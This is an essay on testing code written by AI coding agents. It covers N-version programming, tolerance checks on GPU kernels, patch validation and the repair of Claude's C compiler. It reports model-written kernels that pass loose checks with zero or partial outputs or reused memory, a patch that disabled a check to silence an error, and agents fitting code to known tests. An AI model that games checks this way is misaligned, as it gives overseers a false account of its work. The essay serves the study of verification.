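The same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because of rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight cases made more than one of the programs fail.

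Supporters of N-version programming objected that stricter development practices could keep failures independent. The experiment can't rule that out, because it covered only one problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities.

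### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI agents. They used five agent systems and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination of system and model attempted the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and only four failed because of a wrong output. But 200 random tests usually miss a rare fault. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 98% chance of passing them all, and one that fails on one in 1,000 has an 82% chance.

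Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million cases and compared them with a Python reference program they had checked with 82 unit tests. Twenty-seven programs had no failures, and the worst failed on 10,469 cases. On 429 cases, at least two programs failed, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the failures involved two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead used the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

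Different agents made this mistake in all three languages. In 121 pairs of programs, both failed on exactly the same cases. The two programs came from different agent systems in 87 of these pairs and were written in different languages in 81.

The published totals imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 cases. Two others shared ten further failures, and one failed only on cases where no other program did. A program that failed on just those 419 cases would have had a 92% chance of passing the 200-test screen. The circumcircle mistake almost certainly explains the 419 cases. It affects yes-or-no results, so the programs probably also gave the same wrong output. If a tester had one of the 18 programs and picked a reference at random from the other 47, the chance that the reference shared these failures would have been 17/47, or 36%.

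Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity in the specification. An angle can be measured on either side, as *A* or as 360° − *A*. Both methods lead to the same decision in exact arithmetic, but the agents had to use a supplied comparison function that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by only a tiny fraction of their size. With this function, the methods can lead to different decisions in borderline cases. The reference used one method, and some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other. Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures, although the specification doesn't settle which method is right.

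They trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle rule, but the circle conditions are clear, and the agents used the wrong geometry to evaluate them. Telling the agents to find the smallest enclosing circle might still have prevented the mistake.

The results are overwhelming evidence against independence on this task but weaker evidence about other tasks. Nearly all the shared failures probably come from one misconception, so a different specification might have produced many more or none. This specification has also been public for decades, and the models' training data may have included solutions to it.

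None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any of them would have been a good reference for the other agents' programs. But a tester without a trusted reference would not have known that, because every accepted program had passed the same kind of screen.

### What voting added

Ron and colleagues also combined the 48 programs into all 17,296 possible groups of three. They counted a group as failing on a case if at least two of its programs failed on it. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups had none. They call this result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

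Much of the gain came from programs that didn't need help.

| Programs in the group | Number of groups | Groups without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three without failures | 2,925 | 2,925 |
| Two without failures and one faulty | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| At least two faulty | 7,000 | 1,548 |

A vote always succeeds if two of the three programs never fail, which was true of 10,296 groups. Among the other 7,000 groups, voting masked every failure in 1,548 (22%).

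The average also depends heavily on the worst program, which accounts for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for a single program is 173, and voting reduces it to about 123. Voting works well against failures that only one program has, but doesn't help when two of the three share a failure. Of the 5,452 groups that failed, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 programs that share the 419 failures, and each of these groups fails on all 419 cases. The other 46 contain the two programs that share ten failures.

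A tester can do better by examining every difference instead of accepting the majority's output. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups, the third program is right on all 419 cases. The two faulty programs outvote it, but the disagreement shows that something is wrong. The shared mistake stays hidden only in the 816 groups where all three programs have it. But when programs disagree, someone has to find out which one is right.

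### Combining different models

A study of more tasks better shows how common shared failures are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 competitive programming tasks. They used five languages and three styles of prompt, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests.

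They then simulated votes among three or five programs. They measured the benefit by dividing the actual improvement over the average single program by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. A value of 1 means voting achieved the full improvement, and 0 means it achieved none.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
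| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. A tester who wants a second program should therefore get it from a different model instead of asking the same model to be creative.

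The choice of models to combine also matters. Combining GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible improvement with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs was worse than an average single program.

Programs can fail different tests for the same reason. For one task about patterns on a grid, 34 faulty programs had 16 different combinations of failed tests. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Counting shared failures alone would make them look more independent than they are. Comparing two such programs can still expose the mistake on inputs where only one of them fails.

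Failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance for 72% of program pairs on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. The true difference may be smaller, because each task had about 21 edge-case tests and only 10 ordinary ones, and more tests make an overlap easier to detect. If the difference is real, a second program is least helpful on the unusual inputs where rare faults tend to occur.

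No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability score of 0.98, while voting with GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.97. This is a good argument against voting with a weaker model, but a less convincing one against using the weaker model's program for comparison. That program can still expose a fault in the better one if it is right on an input where the better one is wrong. It will also produce more differences caused by its own mistakes.

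Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so the percentages may not apply to the best agents of late 2026. In their experiment, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but different programs by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Even without a trusted reference, disagreement between programs can show that a model is making errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs on a randomly generated input. If the outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the average error rate, so

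incoherence ≤ 2 × average error rate.

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's programs are wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. But low disagreement doesn't imply a low error rate, because programs that always give the same wrong answer never disagree. Suppose a share θ of programs gives the same wrong answer on an input and the rest are right. Two programs picked at random disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is highest when half the programs are wrong and falls to zero when all of them are.

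Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed a problem in 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks where they had observed at least one wrong output.

Agreement was only moderate evidence of correctness. On MBPP tasks with no observed disagreement, the average error rate was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the corresponding rates were 5% and 11%.

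They then varied the numbers of programs and inputs for one model, GPT-4o.

| Change | Detection rate on MBPP | Detection rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 programs, with 1,000 inputs | 40% to 72% | 33% to 70% |
| From 10 to 50 programs, with 1,000 inputs | 72% to 81% | 70% to 82% |
| From 100 to 10,000 inputs, with 10 programs | 68% to 74% | 66% to 72% |

Writing five times as many programs helped more than running 100 times as many inputs. This makes sense if all ten programs share most of the missed errors, because more inputs can't reveal those, but another program might produce the correct output. However, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised the cost for the MBPP tasks from about $9 to $44. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also increased the detection rate.

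Valentin and colleagues emphasise that their method never raises a false alarm. The mathematics guarantees this only if every input has exactly one correct output. If the request is ambiguous, as the leap-year request was about which calendar to use, two programs can disagree because they follow different reasonable readings. This isn't a coding error, but it gives the user a reason to say which reading they want.

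### When the reference is wrong

A reference program can have errors that the program under test doesn't share. Comparing their outputs can then reveal a difference, but an agent told to match the reference may remove the difference by copying the error.

*WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes a project that faced this problem. WFDB is a widely used C package for heart recordings and other physiological signals, and some of its functions date from 1983. Sameni used Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite its main tools in seven programming languages, with the original C code as the reference. All seven versions passed 1,098 tests that compared their outputs with the expected ones.

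The C package also had faults. Its sorting program could silently delete annotations, the labels that mark events such as heartbeats. For example, if a user wrote annotations at times 5, 0 and 3, only the first remained in the file. If a recording did not specify the number of measurements per second, the package defaulted to 250 without warning. Some tools also reported success to other programs after failing to save their output.

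An exact translation would have reproduced all of these faults. Comparing the seven new versions with each other could not have revealed them either, since each version had to match the C code. People already knew about some bugs in the existing software, and Sameni gave Claude some code that identified them. Later, the project checked every function against its C original and compared apparent errors with the documentation to see whether the behaviour was intended.

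Sameni handled the faults by keeping two references. The original C package provides the expected results for a legacy mode, which preserves the old behaviour and has its own 877 tests. A corrected copy provides them for normal use. In 20 cases, the C programs crashed or gave results that depended on the machine, so the project had to define the correct result itself.

Claude was not allowed to change an expected result to make a test pass. If it suspected an error in the reference, it had to report the evidence and leave the decision to Sameni. Without this rule, an agent could change the reference to match its own mistake, and the test would then fail if anyone fixed the mistake.

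Agreement among the seven versions is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent programs would be. The same model wrote them all from the same C code, the later ones followed the structure of the Python version, and each was revised until it passed the tests. Agreement with the C code is more informative because people wrote that code separately, decades earlier. It shows that the translations are faithful on the tested inputs, but whether the old behaviour is right depends on what the user needs. Someone repeating an old analysis may want the missing annotations left out, but someone starting a new analysis almost certainly wants them included.

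## Comparing the outputs

A test can draw an input from the failure region, compare the program's output with a correct reference output, and still pass because the comparison treats the wrong output as close enough. It is also common for a comparison to reject a correct program because it counts every difference as a failure, even though two programs can give different outputs for the same input and both be correct.

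### A tolerance that accepts zeros

Numerical programs rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after most operations and the result depends on the order of the operations. The usual rule accepts an output *x* against a reference value *y* if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol·|*y*|

Here atol is an absolute tolerance, which is the same for every value, and rtol is a relative tolerance, which grows with the value. A relative tolerance alone would allow no error when *y* is 0. KernelBench sets both tolerances to 10^−2 for 16-bit numbers.

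*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) shows how this rule fails on a softmax task with 393,216 numbers in each row. The correct outputs in a row add up to 1, so each is about 1/393,216, or 2.5 × 10^−6. If a kernel returns 0 instead, the left side of the rule is 2.5 × 10^−6 and the right side is just over 0.01, about 4,000 times as large. An output of all zeros therefore passes. It would also pass at 10^−4, the benchmark's setting for 32-bit numbers.

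Two model-written kernels in the study passed the check in much the same way.

| Output | Typical value | Sum of each row | Result at a tolerance of 10^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct softmax | 2.5 × 10^−6 | 1 | Pass |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Kernel that treats each block of 1,024 numbers as a separate row | 0.001 | 384 | Pass |
| Kernel that fills in only 0.3% of its output | 0 | 0.0026 | Pass |

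For two days, Agarwal and colleagues thought the block kernel was their best result. They examined the other kernel only because its apparent 283-fold speed-up was physically impossible. An all-zero output passed on four of the 60 tasks they checked.

Their main remedy is to divide the error by the size of the correct output, which gives an all-zero output an error of 100%, well above the 2% limit. They also check that each softmax row adds up to 1 and measure how much of its output a kernel has written. They claim that any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. But the block kernel's rows added up to 384, so it must have filled in every block, and the last check would have missed it. The row sum is a property that a wrong output can also satisfy. A kernel that ignored its input and returned 1/393,216 everywhere would pass, although its largest error would be over a third of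 the largest correct value.

### Why one tolerance doesn't fit every program

Relative tolerances are unreliable when large numbers nearly cancel. Suppose a program keeps four significant digits and subtracts 1000.1 from 1000.3. It rounds both to 1000 and returns 0 instead of 0.2. Rounding changed each number by at most 0.03%, but the result is off by 100%. A correct program that adds positive and negative numbers can therefore have a relative error of any size.

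The normal error also varies greatly between operations. *MKEvolve* (2026) measured the largest errors of correct kernels with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. They were about 3 × 10^−5 for softmax and 0.5 for matrix multiplication. A tolerance wide enough for matrix multiplication would be over 16,000 times too wide for softmax.

Tightening a single tolerance used for all operations can reject correct programs. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), the share of GPT-5.5's kernels that counted as correct on single operations fell from 99% at a tolerance of 10^−3 to 83% at 10^−4. The paper attributes the drop to kernels that add numbers in a different but valid order, mostly in operations with long sums. That is plausible, but the percentages alone don't rule out real faults in some of the rejected kernels.

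Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the program being tested. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from a normalisation kernel. A high-precision calculation put one output value at 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, which is almost exact, while the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. As a result, the kernel failed the comparison under PyTorch's default tolerances. Running the reference in higher precision avoids this kind of false alarm.

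Developers who see false alarms tend to loosen the tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One current test allows an absolute error of 10,000. Another test allowed an error of 0.5 while a kernel was reading from the wrong place in memory and corrupting its output. That test also skipped some of the affected cases.

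### Calibrated tolerances

A tester can set the tolerance by measuring how large a correct program's errors usually are, instead of guessing. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) did this for each operation and number format by recording the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, taking the value that 95% of the runs stayed below, and multiplying it by 1.5. Most of the resulting tolerances were far tighter than the hand-picked ones, in one case by a factor of 2,184.

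Sarkar then applied them to seven kernels with planted faults. The share of the 2,467 tests that detected the fault rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. However, 1,882 tests of correct kernels produced 20 false alarms, up from none. Nearly all of the improvement in detection came from faults whose errors had been within the old tolerance. For one faulty softmax kernel with 16-bit numbers, detection rose from 28% to 66% of tests, while for a faulty GELU kernel it stayed at 96%.

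The 1.1% false-alarm rate applies to each test. If false alarms were independent, a correct kernel would have a 66% chance of failing at least one of 100 tests. But the false alarms clustered in a few operations, so some correct kernels would fail repeatedly and others never.

The reported false-alarm rate also probably understates the rate on new inputs, because Sarkar set the tolerances and counted the false alarms on the same runs, all on one GPU model. When Shi applied the same rule to three other libraries, it rejected 31% to 41% of later runs of correct kernels. For those figures, Shi compared each kernel with PyTorch's output in the same number format, whereas Sarkar used a 64-bit reference. But the rule still rejected at least 23% of these runs in every variation Shi tried, including one with a 64-bit reference.

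Calibration doesn't remove the problem with zeros either. Sarkar's calibrated tolerance for 16-bit softmax is 2.29 × 10^−5, almost six times the largest correct value in the task with 393,216 numbers per row, so an all-zero output would still pass. Calibrating on rows of that length would presumably give a smaller tolerance, but a tester would have to know that the length matters.

Shi proposes calculating a separate limit for every output value instead. The tester writes a reference program that specifies where the kernel rounds and to what format. The tool numoracle then tracks the possible rounding errors through the calculation for the input being tested. This table compares numoracle with two fixed rules on kernels from Liger, an open-source library. A fault counts as detected only if the check that rejected the faulty kernel also accepted the correct one on the same input.

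| Comparison | Planted faults detected, out of 53 | Runs of correct kernels rejected, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 40 | 404 (24%) |
| Both tolerances set to 10^−2 | 26 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Limits calculated by numoracle | 50 | 0 |

Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances. Of those that kept false alarms to 1% in every group of inputs, none detected more than 31 of the 53 faults. This is strong evidence for tolerances that depend on the input, although the faults were planted. The method also requires someone to write an annotated reference for each operation, and the tool could not give a verdict on some extreme inputs.

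Even a perfect tolerance misses some faults, because a comparison that accepts every correct output must also accept a faulty program's output if a correct program could have returned it. For example, many normalisation kernels add a tiny constant before taking a square root so that they never divide by zero. Adding it in the wrong place changes ordinary results by about one part in a million, far less than 16-bit rounding does. When the numbers in a row are close to zero, the same mistake changes the result by orders of magnitude. The tester needs to include such rows, because a tighter tolerance would only cause false alarms.

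Comparing only a summary of the output can also hide a fault. Two of Shi's planted faults changed the error score of individual rows, but the test compared only the average over all rows. Comparing the rows one by one exposed both faults.

### What no tolerance can express

A tolerance check can miss a program that gives different results when run twice on the same input, because both results may be within the tolerance. Shah and Shrestha check for this by running a kernel five times and requiring identical bytes, and 126 of the kernels in their audit failed. Parallel programs often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which changes the last digits. This is harmless unless a user needs to reproduce a result exactly, in which case they can't use such a program.

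One kernel in the audit returned every result in the same memory. Each result was correct when the test checked it, but the next call overwrote it. A user who multiplied two pairs of matrices and then compared the results would be comparing the second result with itself. Reusing the memory also explained the kernel's recorded speed-up of about 4x. To detect the overwriting, a test has to keep the first result, call the program again and check that the first result has not changed.

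Tightening the tolerance is only a partial remedy, because a tolerance can't replace the audit's check for NaN and infinite values. Tightening it from 10^−2 to 10^−4 only reduced the number of kernels that passed KernelBench's check but failed the audit from 1,487 to 1,263.

### Differences that are not failures

Many tasks have more than one right answer. If two routes between towns are tied for shortest, two correct route planners may return different ones. The tester should check that each route exists and that both have the same length, instead of checking that the routes match.

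C also leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate the arguments of a function call. If two arguments each print a line, two correct compilers can produce programs that print the lines in different orders.

Undefined behaviour allows even more variation, because the C standard then permits any result. Suppose an agent wants to detect when a signed 32-bit integer *x* is too large to increase, and tests whether *x* + 1 is greater than *x*. For the largest value, 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows, which C leaves undefined. Two correct compilers can then give different results. One may carry out the addition, get −2,147,483,648 and return "false", while the other may assume that overflow never happens and replace the whole test with "true".

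Someone testing the compilers should discard this difference, but someone judging the agent's program should treat it as a real fault, because the check doesn't work under one of the compilers. If someone tests the program with only the first compiler, it passes, and the fault stays hidden until the program is built differently. Undefined behaviour can also mislead an agent repairing a program, as the next section describes.

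In other cases, what counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the program. Shi describes a Liger kernel that was more accurate than the corresponding code from Hugging Face, a widely used source of AI models and software. Liger's developers changed the kernel to round an intermediate value as Hugging Face does. The old kernel was wrong only for users who wanted the same result as Hugging Face rather than the most accurate one.

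### Normalising the outputs

Testers often reduce false alarms by normalising, which means converting both outputs to a common form before comparing them. They may sort the lines, remove the time of day or round the numbers. Each step also removes information that could reveal a fault. If a tester sorts the rows of two database results, the comparison can no longer detect that a query failed to return the newest rows first.

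*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for the repair. The test failed on the broken program and passed on the developers' corrected version, so it looked sound. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the project's official tests do, so it accepted a repair that those tests reject.

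The same test was also too strict in requiring an error message when the list of addresses was empty, so it rejected a repair that the official tests accept. The bug report did not mention the order or the empty list.

A safer approach is to normalise only what the specification leaves open and to test everything else separately. The tester can also keep the original outputs, count the differences that normalising removed and read a few of them.

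### Differences that nobody can judge

Sometimes the specification doesn't determine which of two outputs is right. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems in Python projects. An agent writes a patch, a code change meant to solve the problem, and the benchmark accepts it if it passes certain tests. Wang and colleagues compared 877 accepted patches from three agent systems with the patches the projects' developers had written.

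PatchDiff, a tool that compares two patches, finds functions that the patches affect and prompts a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude tests that give inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of 877 patches, or 30%.

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library that mistakenly rejected certain points for having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch stopped the false error by disabling the check in that situation, so SymPy also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates.

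A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib could not be judged correct or incorrect. The original bug was a crash when the program saved a figure to a file. A reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing area with the agent's patch but kept it with the developers' patch. The bug report didn't specify which behaviour the user wanted.

The overall error rate depends heavily on the undecidable cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, including some that failed the projects' other tests. This estimate counts only the patches they were sure were wrong. If all the undecidable ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31%, and it could be higher still because PatchDiff may have missed differences in the remaining patches.

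In 27% of the examined cases, the difference came from a change the agent made that nobody had requested, compared with 5% where the agent had left something out. A reviewer with little time might therefore start with the unrequested changes.

These results come from older systems, which solved 53% to 62% of the tasks by the benchmark's count, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Differences are still hard to judge. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and recommends reporting uncertain cases separately instead of counting every difference as an error. In one of the studies, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

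SWE-ABS added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests initially required details of the developers' own patch, so SWE-ABS revised or removed them. The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Some of the rejected patches may still be valid alternatives, since the new tests also drew on the developers' patches.

Current agents have trouble with the same balance when they write tests. Lu and colleagues had 12 agent configurations write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74% of the wrong patches and accepted 76% of the correct ones. If half of an agent's patches are wrong, at most 19% of those that pass GPT-5.6 Sol's tests are wrong, compared with at most 25% for Claude Opus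 4.8's.

The best configuration judged every patch for a task correctly in only 9% of tasks. This standard is strict, since each task had about 133 patches and the researchers had removed the easiest tasks. A patch counted as correct if it passed the official tests, even though these may not match the user's request. In the Caddy example, the bug report didn't mention the order of the addresses, so the patch that Lu and colleagues count as wrong may have done what the user asked for.

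## Letting the agent repair the program

When a test fails, the tester can shrink the failing input, give it to the agent with the correct output, and ask the agent to fix the fault. The agent changes the program and adds the input to the regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back. The tester repeats this process, running the generator again after each fix, until a run finds no failures.

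Suppose the tester does this with the leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The generator draws years from 1 to 9999, a test fails, and shrinking reduces the failing input to the year 100. Several repairs would make that test pass.

| Repair | Years from 1 to 9999 with a wrong result | Chance that 100 new tests all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the year 100 as an ordinary year | 74 | 48% |
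| Treat every century year as an ordinary year | 24 | 79% |
| Apply the full Gregorian rule | 0 | 100% |

Changing the result for every century year removes about two-thirds of the failures, so it looks like a proper repair to the tester. But it also makes the function wrong about 2000, which the original got right. Users of a program that only handles years from 1901 to 2099 see a new failure, and the failure rate rises from zero to 0.5%.

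### Why a clean run means less after repairs

Tests run before the last repair don't count towards the 3/*n* bound, because they tested a different program. If test 190,000 fails and the repaired program then passes 10,000 tests, *n* is 10,000.

Repeating the loop until a run is clean has the same weakness as trying many versions of a program and keeping one that passes. If 12 successive versions each have a failure rate of 3/*n*, the chance that at least one passes *n* tests is 46%. In both cases, the remedy is to run a separate set of *n* tests on the final version.

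More tests from the same generator don't solve the larger problem, which is that the repairs remove the faults the generator can reach and may leave all the others. Suppose the generator can reach each fault with probability *q*, and testing finds every fault within reach. If the tester starts out treating every number of faults as equally likely and finds *k* of them, the expected number out of reach is

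(*k* + 1)(1 − *q*)/*q*

If *q* is one half, a program that passes without any repairs has one expected fault that the tests can't reach. A program that passes after 11 repairs has 12, even though the final test results are the same. The number could be much lower if the agent corrects the same misunderstanding throughout the program instead of only where the test failed. But without evidence of that, a long list of repairs is a reason to expect more faults elsewhere.

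### Claude's C Compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a February 2026 post by Carlini on Anthropic's website, describes a compiler that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in two weeks without internet access. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around them, because nobody supervised the agents as they worked. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", or Claude will solve the wrong problem. To find faults in how Claude's compiler handled the Linux kernel, he used the established compiler GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the script switched some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the cause.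 Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, and could build Linux and the game Doom. Carlini reports that its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. New features and repairs often broke working code, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

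Outsiders soon found problems that these tests had missed. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler processed all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini's own demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker. SQLite gave correct results when compiled with Claude's compiler, so it would have passed a test that compared only query results, but a benchmark that took 10 seconds with GCC took more than two hours.

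*Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler accepted four of six deliberately invalid test programs without any warning, including one that stored text in an integer variable. Csmith and YARPGen, the program generators described earlier, are designed to produce only valid programs, so they can't reveal this kind of fault.

Lattner (2026), who started the LLVM compiler project, makes a more general criticism in *The Claude C Compiler*. He read the compiler's source code and found design choices that suggested "optimization toward passing tests". He doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite.

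### Eleven repairs

Regehr (2026) tested how correct the compiler was on programs it had not been built to pass. An earlier report on the project's GitHub page had found that the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These rates are much higher than the 1% failure rate on the test suites, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because a random program uses many features at once and any one of them can make it fail.

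Regehr ran the first version of YARPGen, which computes what each program should print, so it doesn't need a second compiler. He shrank each failing program, usually to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex also had GCC and LLVM to compare with, but no other guidance. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen tests found no miscompiled programs. An overnight Csmith run of about the same size didn't find any either.

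One of the shrunk programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the whole-number part of the result, which should be 1,119,164,001. Regehr doesn't say which repair fixed the error, but one of Codex's summaries describes a fault in how the compiler chose a shortcut for division, which is consistent with it.

Division is slow, so compilers often replace it with multiplication. To divide by 3, a program can multiply by 1,431,655,766 and drop the last 32 bits, which divides by 2^32 and rounds down. The multiplier is (2^32 + 2)/3, so the result before rounding is slightly too high. For numbers below 2^31, the excess is too small to change the rounded result. From 2^31 upwards, the rounded result is one too high whenever the original number leaves a remainder of 2.

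A signed 32-bit integer is always below 2^31, so the shortcut is safe for positive values of that type, but an unsigned one can be almost twice as large. According to Codex's summary, the compiler wrongly assumed that many unsigned values were within the signed range. The number in the test is above 2^31 and leaves a remainder of 2, so the shortcut would return 1,119,164,002. The summary doesn't include the compiler's exact formula, so the actual wrong result may have been different.

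With this shortcut, the fault would affect one in six unsigned 32-bit numbers drawn uniformly at random, but none below about 2.1 billion. Someone who compiled a program to count a shop's orders would probably never notice it.

Ten of the 11 summaries describe mistakes about the size or sign of numbers. The eleventh describes a shortcut that could lead to a decision based on the wrong value. Regehr thinks most of the bugs are mistakes someone might make after reading the C standard carelessly, and says you would not find them in a serious compiler.

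### When the failing input is invalid

Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr gave it a poorly shrunk program with undefined behaviour. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, a post on Regehr's blog, warns that compilers can disagree about such a program without having a bug. There may therefore have been nothing to repair.

Shrinking can turn a valid program into an invalid one. Suppose a function contains the line "int x = 5;" and later prints x. If the shrinking tool deletes "= 5", x no longer has a defined value, and the program may print different numbers when built with two different compilers. The tool keeps the change because the outputs differ. An agent given the shortened program may then alter a correct compiler to match the other's output.

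Regehr easily noticed the mistake and discarded Codex's work. Someone who leaves the loop running overnight needs an automatic check that each shrunk input is still valid. Property-based testing has the same problem when a property holds only for some inputs. For example, a function that inserts a number into a sorted list may be correct, but shrinking could give it an unsorted list.

### What the overnight runs support

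By the rule of three, each clean run puts an upper bound of 15 in a million on the rate of miscompiled programs for that generator. At the rate in the earlier report, 200,000 Csmith programs would have produced about 28,000 failures. This is a large improvement, even allowing for the small size of the first sample.

The Csmith run is better evidence than the YARPGen run because Codex repaired the compiler in response to failures that YARPGen found. If Codex had only fitted the compiler to YARPGen's programs, Csmith would probably have found more failures. Regehr also moved on to Csmith only after the repairs were finished, so the bound from the Csmith run needs no correction for repeated attempts.

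But the Csmith run is only partly fresh evidence. Regehr's research group built both generators, and both make heavy use of integer arithmetic, where most of the 11 bugs were. Both runs would miss a fault in a feature that neither generator uses. Regehr also doesn't report a Csmith run of his own from before the repairs, so other changes to the compiler may have removed some of the 14 earlier failures.

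Regehr limits his conclusion to the part of C that the two tools generate. He says the compiler was 11 changes away from giving "a reasonable impression of being correct" on that part. He had thought the compiler might be so specialised for its original tests that it could never handle C more generally. The result is therefore good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lattner's criticism, although the original failures support Lattner's doubts about the compiler as first released.

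Regehr has no doubt that the compiler contains more basic bugs outside the tools' scope. He also doesn't know whether the repairs are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, because he didn't try to understand the code.

Longer runs would lower the bound without widening its scope. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith developers, who spent about six years of processor time testing the compiler CompCert and found no cases where its 2011 development version generated wrong code. A different generator can find more bugs. In *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr describe a later version of YARPGen that targets loop optimisations and found 122 bugs in several compilers, including GCC and LLVM. Claude's compiler does little optimisation, so this version might find few such bugs in it today. But if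 someone asked an agent to make the compiler's output faster, the overnight runs would provide almost no evidence about the new code.

### When the agent knows the tests

An agent that knows the tests can fit a program to them on its first attempt. In *KernelBench-Verified*, a July 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Stanford, seven models wrote GPU kernels after seeing the code that generated the test inputs. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so ReLU had no effect on them.

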